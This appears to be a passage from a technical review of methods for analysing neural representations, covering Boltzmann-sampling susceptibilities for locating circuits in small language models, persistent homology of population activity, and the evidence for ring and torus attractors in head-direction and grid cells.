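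These replies rule out two specific hidden inputs, but not an unidentified one. Meshulam and Bialek acknowledge that a hidden variable could come from outside the network or emerge within it. A stronger test would move a network towards and away from the supposed critical point. Researchers can do this to some extent with neurons in a dish, where changing the mix of excitatory and inhibitory cells by a few percent transforms the activity, but they have few ways to do it in an intact brain.

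### The loss as an energy

For an artificial network, the researcher already knows every weight and wants to know what each part of the network does. One approach is to treat the trained weights w* as one state among many and study the others nearby. Let L(w) be the loss, a measure of the network's average prediction error. The nearby weights get the probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

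The first term is the Boltzmann distribution with the loss as its energy. The number of data points, n, and the inverse temperature, β, set how strongly it penalises extra loss. The second term keeps the weights close to w*.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples. At each step it estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly against this gradient and back towards w*, and adds random noise. The weights keep moving around the trained solution, mostly where the loss is low.

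How far the weights can move depends on the shape of the loss. Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region of weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ.

For a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If b has no effect and the loss is a², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A loss that rises quadratically in all d directions has λ = d/2, and redundant weights lower λ. A low λ therefore means a simpler solution, which constrains fewer combinations of weights. Researchers estimate λ as nβ times the average rise in loss among the samples. When the loss is quadratic in every direction, each weight contributes ½ to this estimate, which agrees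 with the definition.

### Why a susceptibility is a covariance

The local learning coefficient describes a solution on one dataset. To learn what a component does, we can measure how it responds when the data change slightly. If we replace a small fraction h of the data with another kind of text, such as computer code, the loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original data. Let φ be the rise in the original loss when only one component's weights vary. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ.

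Computing this directly would mean sampling again for every new dataset. But h enters the distribution only through the factor exp(−nβhΔL). Differentiating that factor brings down −nβΔL, and differentiating Z subtracts the product of the averages. The result is

χ = −(average of φΔL − average of φ × average of ΔL) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

So samples from the original distribution are enough to estimate χ. Suppose the sampler visits two settings of the weights equally often, with φ = 0 and ΔL = 0 at the first, and φ = 1 and ΔL = 0.2 at the second. The covariance is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so χ = −0.05. To check this with nβ = 1, replacing a tenth of the data lowers the probability of the second setting from 50% to 49.5%. The average of φ therefore falls by 0.005, which matches 0.05 × 0.1. Physicists use the same identity to predict how a magnet responds to a weak field from its fluctuations when there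 is no field.

### Findings in language models

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers calculated a susceptibility for each head on each of many thousands of tokens in context. A value below the head's average means that changes to the head that worsen the model overall also make that token less likely, so the head appears to help predict it. A value above the average suggests that the head suppresses the token.

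They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for the most variance in this table. The first pattern was nearly the same in every head and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

The second pattern picked out five heads that earlier researchers had identified by switching heads off. These form the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "Art" after the next "Prior". The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four models trained from different starting points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A third pattern partly matched heads that close brackets, though less clearly.

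In this small model, the method recovered a circuit that researchers already knew. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tested whether the Boltzmann sampling was necessary by replacing it with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The results for 32 components then looked very similar to one another, which made the components harder to tell apart. The shape of the loss therefore contributes information that Gaussian noise misses.

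*Patterning* (2026) runs the method in reverse, choosing changes to the training data that should produce a desired internal structure. In a small language model, its experiments stunted a structure associated with spacing characters and grew a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. In networks that learned to check whether parentheses balance, the researchers selected which of two algorithms the network learned by changing the data to target the algorithms' local learning coefficients. These experiments are stronger evidence than correlations in a trained model, because the researchers changed the data and got the structure they predicted. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the approach to much larger models.

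### What the sampling costs and leaves uncertain

Each component needs its own set of samples, so the cost grows with the number of components. For a single training snapshot, Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to analyse all 384 attention heads of a model with 410 million parameters, and about $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. They expect no technical barrier up to 10 billion parameters, but they doubt that principal component analysis alone will find the interesting structure in larger models.

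The samples are also approximate, and successive samples resemble each other. Baker and colleagues write that it is poorly understood how the sampler's settings affect the results, and they name sampling quality as the method's main limitation.

Ordinary training doesn't draw weights from a Boltzmann distribution either. This matters little when studying a finished model, because the distribution is only used to explore nearby weights. It matters more for *Patterning*, which assumes that training finds the solutions that are most probable under the distribution. The paper describes this assumption as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

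Susceptibilities come closer than probes to showing what a model uses, because they measure how its predictions change when the sampler alters a component. But varying a head's weights disturbs everything the head does at once. Showing that a model uses a particular property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, requires changing that property in the model's activity.

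## Persistent homology: counting the holes in a cloud of responses

Persistent homology describes the overall shape of an activity manifold by counting its separate pieces, loops and cavities. Like a Boltzmann model of spikes, it doesn't require the responses to be grouped into classes.

### Why discard distances

The joint activity of the cells that track head direction forms a closed loop. The loop's exact shape depends on which cells the electrodes pick up and how fast each one fires. If one cell fired ten times as fast, the loop would stretch tenfold along that cell's axis, but it would still be a loop. Recordings from two animals can therefore differ in nearly every distance between points and still have the same topology, meaning the properties that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing.

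Ignoring distances also loses information that matters for function. A wide ring and a very narrow one have the same topology, but a readout can tolerate much more noise when distinguishing opposite sides of the wide one.

Betti numbers record what remains. The first three, β₀, β₁ and β₂, count connected components, independent loops and enclosed cavities.

| Shape | Components (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Cavities (β₂) |
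|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface only) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A loop counts only if it can't shrink to a point without leaving the surface. Any loop on a sphere can shrink this way, so the sphere's β₁ is 0. A torus is shaped like an inner tube. One of its loops runs the long way round the tube, and the other runs round its cross-section. The cavity is the space inside the tube that holds air.

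### From points to a barcode

A recording of 1,200 responses is a set of 1,200 separate points, so it has 1,200 components and no loops. To find the shape the points came from, we can grow a ball around each one, all at the same rate. Components merge as the balls meet. A chain of overlapping balls may close into a loop around an empty region, and the loop disappears once the balls fill that region. Eventually all the balls merge into one lump without holes.

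The computer records the scale at which each feature appears (its birth) and the scale at which it disappears (its death). In the barcode, each feature is a bar that runs from its birth to its death. Long bars are more likely to reflect the underlying surface, while short ones usually come from accidental gaps between samples.

Most software replaces the balls with a simpler construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, which needs only the distances between pairs of points. It links two points if they are at most r apart, fills in a triangle as soon as all three sides are present, and fills in a tetrahedron as soon as all six edges are. (Two balls meet when their radius is r/2, so papers that use the radius as the scale give values half as large.)

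The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are enough to see the whole process.

| Distance r | Links | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.41 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 and above | The sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

The bars for all four components start at 0. Three end at 1, when the corners merge, and the fourth never ends. The loop's bar runs from 1 to √2, about 1.41.

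Before any triangles are filled, the number of independent loops is the number of links, minus the number of points, plus the number of components. At r = 1 this is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. At r = 1.41 it is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, but the four triangles are now filled. The outlines of three of them are independent loops, so filling them removes all three loops. The four triangles also enclose a cavity, which the solid tetrahedron fills at the same r.

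With more points, the loop stands out more clearly. For 99 points spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, its bar runs from 0.06, the distance between neighbours, to 1.73, the side length of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle.

### Small errors and outliers

Firing rates are never exact, so a barcode is useful only if small errors change it slightly. The stability theorem guarantees that they do. If every point in each of two clouds lies within δ of some point in the other, we can pair up their bars so that matching ends differ by at most 2δ and any unpaired bars are at most 4δ long. For example, if each corner of the square moves by at most 0.05, the loop must appear by 1.1 and last until at least 1.31.

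Blumberg and Lesnick (2020) point out in *Stability of 2-Parameter Persistent Homology* that the theorem doesn't protect against outliers. Its condition applies to every point, so a single outlier can violate it. If we add a fifth point at the centre of the square, it links to all four corners at 0.71. When the sides appear at 1, they complete four triangles that cover the whole square, so the loop never forms. The theorem still holds, because the new point is 0.71 from the nearest corner, which allows the ends of bars to move by up to 1.41.

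Several methods reduce this sensitivity to outliers. *A Robust Persistent Homology* (2025) proposes trimming the data. *Robust Topological Inference* (2014) replaces the distance to the nearest data point with a typical distance to a fixed fraction of the data, which one stray point barely affects. Blumberg and Lesnick vary a density threshold along with the scale, but two-parameter analyses generally have no equivalent of the barcode.

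Noise spread over many neurons can hide a loop even when no point falls in its middle. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 along each axis. The noise puts even close neighbours on the circle about √(2 × 50 × 0.25²) = 2.5 apart. Opposite points are about 3.2 apart, so the circle is hard to detect from the distances.

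Damrich and colleagues recovered the loop by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring how easily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another. Measuring distance by the shortest route along the links worked less well, probably because a single stray link across the loop creates a shortcut.

### Processing before the barcode

Researchers process neural recordings in several steps before computing a barcode, and each step can create or hide a loop. One example is *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, a study of neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves around.

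The researchers smoothed the spikes of awake rats with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, then sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds. Smoothing reduces the randomness of individual spikes. But if the smoothing window is as long as a trip round the loop, each response becomes an average over the whole loop, and the loop shrinks towards its centre. In a short recording, smoothing can also produce a continuous path that crosses itself by chance and closes a loop.

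Next, they kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average activity. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) repeated the analysis with 15,000 randomly chosen moments, and the resemblance to a torus fell drastically. In simulated grid cells that fired independently at each position, random selection increased the resemblance. The barcode therefore describes the population at its most active, which may differ from its usual behaviour.

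The researchers then reduced the data to six principal components, the directions with the most variance. This removes much of the noise, but any projection can change the topology. A coiled spring has no closed loop but looks like a circle from one end, and a circle looks like a line from the side. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn more generally that patterns from dimensionality reduction can mislead. The grid-cell researchers supported their choice of six components by showing that later ones carried little information about the rat's position. They also reported that the two loops of the torus stood out most clearly with six, which is a less independent reason.

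Finally, they thinned the cloud to 1,200 points. Their method favours points in dense neighbourhoods, which removes strays but could leave a gap in a ring if the animal rarely visits part of it. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) instead repeatedly added the point farthest from those already chosen. This method covers the whole cloud evenly, and the stability theorem limits how much it can change the barcode, but it tends to keep outliers.

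The results also depend on how distance is measured. The grid-cell study started with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two responses and ignores their lengths, so it can hide structure that consists only of changes in overall activity. The researchers then converted these distances into a measure of how strongly two points belong to the same neighbourhood, partly because raw distances are unreliable in many dimensions.

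### Reading coordinates off a loop

A barcode shows that a loop exists but not where each response lies on it. Persistent cohomology gives the same barcode and also those positions. It assigns a whole number to every link so that the numbers add up to 0 around any filled triangle and 1 around the detected loop.

The square's four sides could get 0, 0, 0 and 1. A least-squares fit then spreads the full turn as evenly as possible over the links. Each side becomes a quarter turn, so the corners get 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The calculation works only at a scale where the loop exists, here from 1 to just under 1.41. A torus needs two such angles, one for each loop.

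The angle's starting point and direction are arbitrary, so experimenters compare the angles with behaviour afterwards. Kang and colleagues did this with simulated grid cells, using a real rat's path through an enclosure 180 cm wide. They shifted, rotated and scaled their reconstructions to fit the true path. Without spiking noise, nearly all the fitted reconstructions were within 4 cm of that path on average. Like other decoding results, this is evidence only that the information could be used.

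### What a shuffle test rules out

Researchers need a rule for deciding which bars are long. Kang and colleagues rank the bars by length, find the largest gap between consecutive lengths, and count the bars above it as real. This rule always selects at least one bar, even when the data are pure noise.

Researchers use a shuffle test to check whether bars as long as the observed ones would appear without coordination between neurons. The grid-cell researchers shifted each neuron's activity in time by a separate random amount and repeated all the processing. They did this 1,000 times and used the longest bar from the shuffled data as the threshold, separately for loops and cavities. Shifting preserves each neuron's firing rate and rhythm but destroys its timing relative to the others. In *CANNs*, a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, He, Tuerhong and colleagues (2026) note that S shuffles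 can't give a p-value below 1/(S + 1), which is about 0.02 for 50 shuffles and 0.001 for 1,000.

Passing the test is evidence that the neurons do not fire independently, but many kinds of coordinated activity could pass it. He and colleagues list correlated firing, uneven sampling and the removal of principal components among the causes of long bars. An animal's surroundings can also contribute. If a rat runs laps on a circular track, the activity of neurons that respond to its position will trace a loop, whether or not the connections between them favour a loop.

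A significant result also doesn't show how closely the data match the proposed shape. di Sarra and colleagues scored each barcode's similarity to that of an ideal torus, from 0 to 1. All six groups of grid cells from the earlier study had passed the shuffle test. But across nine recordings of these groups, using only cells without a preferred head direction, loops scored between 0.45 and 0.78 and cavities between 0.34 and 0.86. A torus should have two loops with bars clearly longer than the rest, but in one group several loops had bars of similar length.

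Even a perfect barcode can fit more than one shape. A sphere with two hoops attached at one point has the same Betti numbers as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* therefore adds conditions. The Betti numbers determine the shape if the data come from a surface that is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges and has two distinct sides.

The arithmetic used to compute the barcode affects the last condition. Software counts holes using arithmetic modulo a prime number, and He and colleagues use 2. Modulo 2, a torus has the same Betti numbers as a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. The grid-cell study used 47, which distinguishes the two because a Klein bottle then has only one loop and no cavity.

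### How many points and how many cells

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn, 2024) identifies run time and memory as a bottleneck. Finding cavities can require considering every tetrahedron the points can form, and the number of tetrahedra grows as the fourth power of the number of points. 1,200 points can form about 86 billion tetrahedra, and 15,000 can form about 2 quadrillion. Software can avoid storing most of them, but this growth is why researchers thin their data so heavily.

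Kang and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much recording the method needs. They generated 1,000 seconds of firing rates, sampled them every 0.2 seconds, and reduced the resulting 5,000 points to 1,000. They repeated each condition 100 times and counted a run as a success if exactly two loops stood out by the largest-gap rule.

About 20 idealised grid cells were enough to find the two loops reliably, but the recording had to last at least 100 seconds. With realistic variability in spiking, the method needed about 80 cells. Kang and colleagues caution that real recordings may need substantially more. Their criterion was also lenient because it ignored the cavity. In one of the real recordings that di Sarra and colleagues analysed, the resemblance to a torus changed little up to about 50 cells, then rose almost linearly up to the full 149.

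The simulations also show which complications more cells can overcome. The method still found the torus when other kinds of neuron were present, as long as there were fewer than two of them per grid cell. It also worked on random mixtures of the cells' activity, so researchers may not need to separate every neuron's spikes. But adding cells did not help once their firing patterns varied too much from the regular lattice. The method also failed when the lattice spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the animal could not visit enough positions to trace the whole torus.

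## Rings and tori in recorded brain activity

Theorists predicted a ring for head-direction cells and a torus for grid cells well before anyone could record enough neurons to look for them. Researchers have since found both shapes. How much this supports the theory depends on what else could have produced the same shapes.

### The ring of head-direction cells

A head-direction cell fires fastest when the animal's head points in one particular direction, and different cells prefer different directions. Even in darkness, the cells' activity follows the animal's turns. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) describes the explanation that theorists proposed several decades ago, the ring attractor. If the cells are pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, each one excites its neighbours and inhibits the cells on the far side. These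 connections gather activity into a single bump and can hold it at any point on the circle, while signals about turning move it round. The ring attractor is an example of a continuous attractor, a network whose connections hold its activity on a continuous family of stable states.

Each position of the bump is one population response, so the responses together should form a ring, wherever the cells sit in the tissue. The ring should also persist without sensory input, and activity that moves off the ring should return to it.

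Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, looked for the ring in recordings from seven mice moving freely in a box. They found the longest-lived loop in the neural activity, gave each moment an angle on that loop, and only then compared the angles with the direction of the mouse's head. The two matched well, and the neural angle accounted for the cells' firing better than the tracked direction did. One recording had 90 episodes, averaging about two seconds, in which the two differed and the neural angle fitted the spikes better. The mouse's internal sense of direction may have drifted in these episodes, but errors in the camera tracking could explain some of them. The neural angle also has an advantage in predicting the cells' activity because it was computed from that activity.

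A ring in the neural activity of an awake mouse is weak evidence for an attractor. Directions form a circle, so cells tuned to direction would trace a ring even if they were not connected to one another.

Sleep provides a better test of the attractor model because, in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the head-direction system disengages from the outside world and its activity drifts as if the animal were turning. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) computes this virtual direction from the shape of the population's activity. In mice, the ring in REM sleep is nearly the same as the waking one, and activity that strays from it tends to return, as the model requires. Hermansen and colleagues also recovered the ring in slow-wave sleep, where earlier analyses had missed it. These recordings can't show whether the connections that maintain the ring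 are among the recorded cells or run through other brain areas.

The fruit fly provides the anatomical evidence that is missing in mammals, because its "compass" neurons have the connections of a ring attractor as well as the dynamics. Their bump of activity follows the fly's turns and stays in place when the fly stops. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, adds that the bump may partly follow, jump or become unstable when experimenters make what the fly sees conflict with how it moves. This suggests the network does more than pass its input along.

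### Why a module of grid cells should form a torus

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal lattice. Grid cells belong to modules, and the lattices within a module have nearly the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. As *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) explains, the activity of the whole module therefore repeats from one tile of the lattice to the next.

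If the spacing is 80 cm, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate when a rat walks 80 cm along one axis of the lattice. The same happens along a second axis, at 60° to the first. Each population response therefore corresponds to one position within a rhombus-shaped tile. Opposite edges of the tile are equivalent, and joining them forms a torus.

Attractor models of grid cells extend the head-direction model to two dimensions. The models place the cells on an imaginary sheet whose opposite edges are joined, and the bump of activity moves across the sheet as the animal moves across the floor.

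### The torus in three rats

*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* tested this prediction with recordings of 7,671 units in and around the entorhinal cortex of three rats. The researchers identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells and ran the main analysis on the cells without a preferred head direction. In recordings made while the rats foraged in a square arena 1.5 m wide, every module's barcode had the four long bars of a torus, all longer than any bar from 1,000 shuffles.

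The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, a circle with two arms crossing it. The track disrupted the regular lattices of individual cells, but the torus remained. The researchers measured where on the torus each cell fired most, both on the track and while the rats slept in a high-walled opaque box, and compared these positions with those from the open arena.

| Compared with the open arena | Mean shift in a cell's position on the torus | Mean correlation between firing maps on the torus |
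|---|---|---|
| Wagon-wheel track | 31.5° | 0.79 |
| REM sleep | 31.5° | 0.80 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 29.8° | 0.83 |
| Cells shuffled | about 136° | about 0.01 |

The sleep figures cover only the modules with a torus, which were five of the six in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. One module had no torus in either stage, perhaps because it contributed only 72 cells. Another had a torus in REM sleep but not in slow-wave sleep, although one appeared there when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. They selected these cells after the full set had shown no torus, so this torus is weaker evidence than the four found without such a selection.

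Some independent evidence supports separating the cells in this way. A second class, whose firing follows the brain's theta rhythm of about 8 cycles per second, contained 80% of the grid cells that also prefer a head direction. In the two modules with the most cells of this class, their activity contained a loop that matched the rat's head direction. Mixing these cells with the others could therefore obscure the torus.

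### From a torus to an attractor

The argument from these results to the standard attractor model depends on four premises:

- The activity lies on a torus, and not on another shape with the same barcode.
- The torus is more than a by-product of regular firing fields and the animal's movement through them.
- The torus persists when the outside inputs that could have imposed it change.
- Activity on a torus comes from connections that are themselves arranged as a torus.

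In *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025) tested whether the shape could instead be the sphere with two hoops, which has the same barcode as a torus. Carrying one loop of a torus all the way round the other sweeps out the surface that encloses the cavity, whereas the loops on the sphere with hoops are unrelated to its cavity. The cup product, an operation that combines two loops, therefore gives a non-zero result only for the torus.

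Ivshina and colleagues' test confirmed a torus in 17 of 27 datasets from the grid-cell study. The other ten are not strong evidence against a torus, because noise can make the test miss one. In simulations, the test always detected the torus at low noise. At the highest noise level, it never did with 150 sampled points, but it did in 80% of trials with 250.

The second premise fails for the open arena. Cells with periodic, evenly spread firing fields trace a torus as the animal explores, whatever mechanism produces the fields. In feedforward models, grid cells get their patterns from other cells, such as hippocampal place cells, and don't need connections with one another. *Toroidal topology* acknowledges that both feedforward and attractor mechanisms can generate a torus. The waking barcodes therefore confirm that the modules are regular, but they aren't evidence for attractor models over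 feedforward ones.

The wagon-wheel track is somewhat more informative. Because the cells kept their positions on the torus while their lattices changed, the cells in a module must have shared most of the distortion. An attractor would explain this, since the track could change how places map onto the torus without changing the torus itself. But cells that received the same distorted input could also change together. Di Sarra and colleagues point out that the track contains circles, which may themselves add loops to the activity.

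The best evidence for the third premise comes from recordings made during sleep. A sleeping rat gets no information from its surroundings about a changing position, and the correlations between place cells in the hippocampus change. If grid cells got their pattern from place cells, the relations between grid cells should change too, but they stayed largely the same. This counts against feedforward models based on place cells. Grid cells could still get the torus from another area with its own attractor, and *Toroidal topology* allows for feedforward mechanisms operating alongside the attractor.

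### The shape of the wiring

The fourth premise is false in at least one model. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* simulates 100 grid cells that receive input from 225 cells resembling place cells and develop hexagonal firing maps as a virtual animal explores. The connections among the grid cells formed a torus in one set of 100 runs and a ring in another. The activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 76 runs with torus-shaped wiring and in 82 with ring-shaped wiring. Wiring the cells in an open-ended line also produced toroidal activity. Without connections among the grid cells, their lattices didn't align and the activity formed a sheet with edges.

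In this model, the connections matter, but the shape of the activity doesn't reveal the shape of the wiring. A ring of neurons can wind through two-dimensional space in several ways, and the inputs supply the structure that the ring lacks. The simulated animal was always exploring, so it is not yet known whether a ring-shaped network could maintain toroidal activity during sleep, without spatial input.

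The wiring was easier to detect in a different analysis, where each point represented one neuron's firing map rather than the population's activity at one location. A single loop appeared in 86% of the ring-shaped networks. Of the torus-shaped networks, 69 showed two loops without a cavity and only 27 showed a full torus, possibly because 100 neurons provide too few points.

Standard attractor models also assume that all the cells in a module have exactly the same spacing and orientation. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules* (2025) finds that both vary from cell to cell in the same recordings that revealed the torus. The researchers don't consider this a direct challenge to attractor models, because the torus is present despite the variation. How the variation affects the network's structure is an open question.

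### Spike timing and brain rhythms

di Sarra and colleagues tested whether regular firing fields are enough to produce the torus in real recordings. They shifted every spike by a random amount of time and recalculated their score for how closely the barcode resembles that of an ideal torus. Small shifts made little difference, but beyond a critical size the score fell sharply. The critical size ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds across six modules. Shifts somewhat larger than this destroyed the torus while barely changing the hexagonal firing maps of single cells.

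Regular fields always produce a torus in average firing rates, but real spikes are noisy, and the noise can hide the torus unless the cells' firing is coordinated in time.

The critical times are much longer than the 10 to 20 milliseconds over which a single neuron sums its inputs, and much shorter than the several seconds a rat takes to move from one firing field to the next. They are closer to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta (about 125 milliseconds) and eta (about 250 milliseconds). Di Sarra and colleagues therefore simulated 75 unconnected grid cells whose firing rates depended on the rat's position and could also rise and fall with shared rhythms. The simulated barcodes resembled the real ones when the rhythms were included, but the resemblance was much weaker and varied more from run to run when they were not.

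A shared rhythm helps because the analysis uses only the moments of highest activity. These moments tend to fall at the rhythm's peaks, when the population's activity is more regular. Without a shared rhythm, they are mostly moments when cells happened to fire extra spikes, and this randomness blurs the pattern.

di Sarra and colleagues conclude that their results fit feedforward models better than attractors that track position from movement, because the simulated cells formed a torus without any connections. They add that connections could still stabilise a pattern that arises in another way. Their simulations do show that a waking torus doesn't require an attractor. The experiment with shifted spikes is less decisive, since random shifts would also destroy coordination that came from an attractor.

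Their analysis covers only the open arena, so they haven't answered the argument from sleep. Theta can't be essential to the torus, because the torus persisted in four modules during slow-wave sleep, which the original researchers identified partly by weak theta activity. But a slower rhythm could have the same effect. In the simulations, a single rhythm gave a high average score whatever its frequency, although the results were most consistent near eta and theta.

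### Two-dimensional tori during one-dimensional running

An animal in an open arena moves in two dimensions, and the torus is also two-dimensional. To separate the dimension of the torus from that of the movement, Hermansen and colleagues analysed recordings of mice on running wheels. They had no two-dimensional firing maps for many of these mice, so they grouped neurons by the correlations in their activity and computed a barcode for each group.

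One mouse explored an arena and also ran on a wheel. The same group of cells formed a torus in both settings, and each cell kept its place on it. Other mice ran along a 4 m virtual track with their heads held still. In one of them, three groups of 25, 49 and 65 neurons had barcodes that suggested tori. Each group's activity appeared to visit every region of its torus, although the mouse ran only in a straight line. A straight path can do this if it crosses the lattice at a slant, because it then enters each new tile at a different point and takes a new course round the torus.

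Seventeen more groups in the remaining 118 recordings behaved similarly. This number doesn't measure how common tori are, because the researchers selected groups whose activity matched an ideal hexagonal torus.

Changes to the virtual scene altered how the activity moved along the torus but left the torus intact. When the scenery moved half as far for each turn of the wheel, the activity travelled farther round the torus per run in 14 of 15 groups. This suggests that the activity partly followed the mouse's own movement. When the experimenters lowered the contrast of the landmarks, the match between positions on the track and on the torus quickly broke down, and it returned when they restored the contrast. Cells also kept their places on the torus in darkness, but this is a weaker test than sleep because a running mouse still gets signals from its own movement.

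### Reading movement from the torus

A point on the torus gives the animal's position within one tile of the lattice, but not which tile the animal is in. At a lattice spacing of 80 cm, the 1.5 m arena has the area of about four tiles. Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, recovered movement by tracking each crossing from one tile to the next.

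If one of the two torus angles changes from 350° to 10° within a fraction of a second, the animal has probably moved forward by 20°, not back by 340°, so the running total becomes 370°. Doing this for both angles unrolls the path on the torus into a path on a plane. The method needs only one module of cells and no training data. The unrolled path may be rotated, stretched or skewed relative to the real one, so Yao and Yoon fitted it to the real path before measuring the error.

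On a one-dimensional track, the median error over 617 runs was 3.6% of the track's length. In the grid-cell study's open-arena recordings, the error for 40-second stretches was 0.120 of the arena's width (about 18 cm), compared with 0.288 (about 43 cm) for mismatched paths. The reconstruction of the whole session had the wrong overall shape, probably in part because a single mistake about a crossing displaces everything after it.

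A single module therefore carries enough information to follow short movements, which is evidence that the brain could use it for this. The error figures depend on a fit to the true path, which supplies the scale and orientation. A later brain area would have to learn these in some other way, perhaps from landmarks.

The size of the torus also affects how precisely a later brain area could read position from it. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* (2025) finds that the torus-like manifold expands as the animal runs faster, which would make nearby positions easier to tell apart if the noise stayed the same.

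### Whether behaviour depends on the torus

None of these observations shows that an animal uses the ring or the torus to decide where to go. In the open arena, the rats were looking for randomly scattered crumbs, which they could find without knowing their own position. A brain area that merely received a copy of the grid cells' activity would give all the same results, even if the animal made no use of that copy.

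Errors in navigation could provide more relevant evidence. Rybakken and colleagues identified episodes in which the angle on the ring differed from the mouse's true heading. If a mouse heading for a known goal went off course by the same angle, that would suggest a link between the ring and the mouse's choice of route. But a misleading landmark could shift both the angle on the ring and the route without either affecting the other. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to move the activity along the ring or torus directly, leave the surroundings unchanged, and see whether the animal changed course.

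## Topology as a descriptor of layers, models and brain regions

Theorists had predicted the ring and the torus, but nobody has a comparable prediction for an image classifier or for most of the visual cortex. Researchers studying these systems instead use topology as a descriptor. They compute Betti numbers or barcodes for each layer, region or stimulus and check whether the results correspond to what the system does.

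### Do classifiers simplify the shape of their data?

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) proposed that classifiers work by changing the topology of their data. They built three datasets, each with two entangled classes. In the first, one class filled nine discs and the other filled the space around them. The second had nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, one ring from each class. In the third, nine hollow spheres of one class each sat between a larger sphere and a ball of the other class. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

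The Betti numbers of the tracked class started at (9, 0, 0) for the discs, (9, 9, 0) for the rings and (9, 0, 9) for the spheres. They had nearly always fallen to (1, 0, 0), a single piece without holes, by the output. The loops of the interlocked rings persisted through the most layers. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the last few layers.

The speed of the fall depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The fall was fastest with rectified linear units (ReLU), slower with "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and slowest with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to whether the function is reversible. Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so apart from rounding errors it can't merge two pieces or close a hole. ReLU can collapse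 whole regions because it isn't reversible.

They also trained ten-layer networks, with ten units in most layers, to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the zeros, at the finest of three scales.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 525 | 408 | 233 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
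| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of scale matters a great deal. At the coarsest scale, the sum was already 1 at the input, so there was nothing to simplify.

The leaky ReLU row is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because leaky ReLU is as reversible as tanh. Layers 1 to 8 all have ten units, and a square matrix of trained weights is almost never exactly singular, so the map from layer 1 to layer 8 should preserve the topology of the underlying surface. Yet the count fell from 340 to 1, which must have been due to changes in the relative distances between points.

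In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ReLU networks with a method that doesn't measure distances between responses. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and applies a different linear map in each. It can change the topology of the data only by giving different inputs the same output, so Beshkov's algorithm searches for pairs of regions whose outputs overlap. On the three simulated datasets, the original method again showed a rapid early fall, but the points actually merged much more gradually. The algorithm checks only regions that contain data, so it may miss some merging, and it requires too much computation for large networks.

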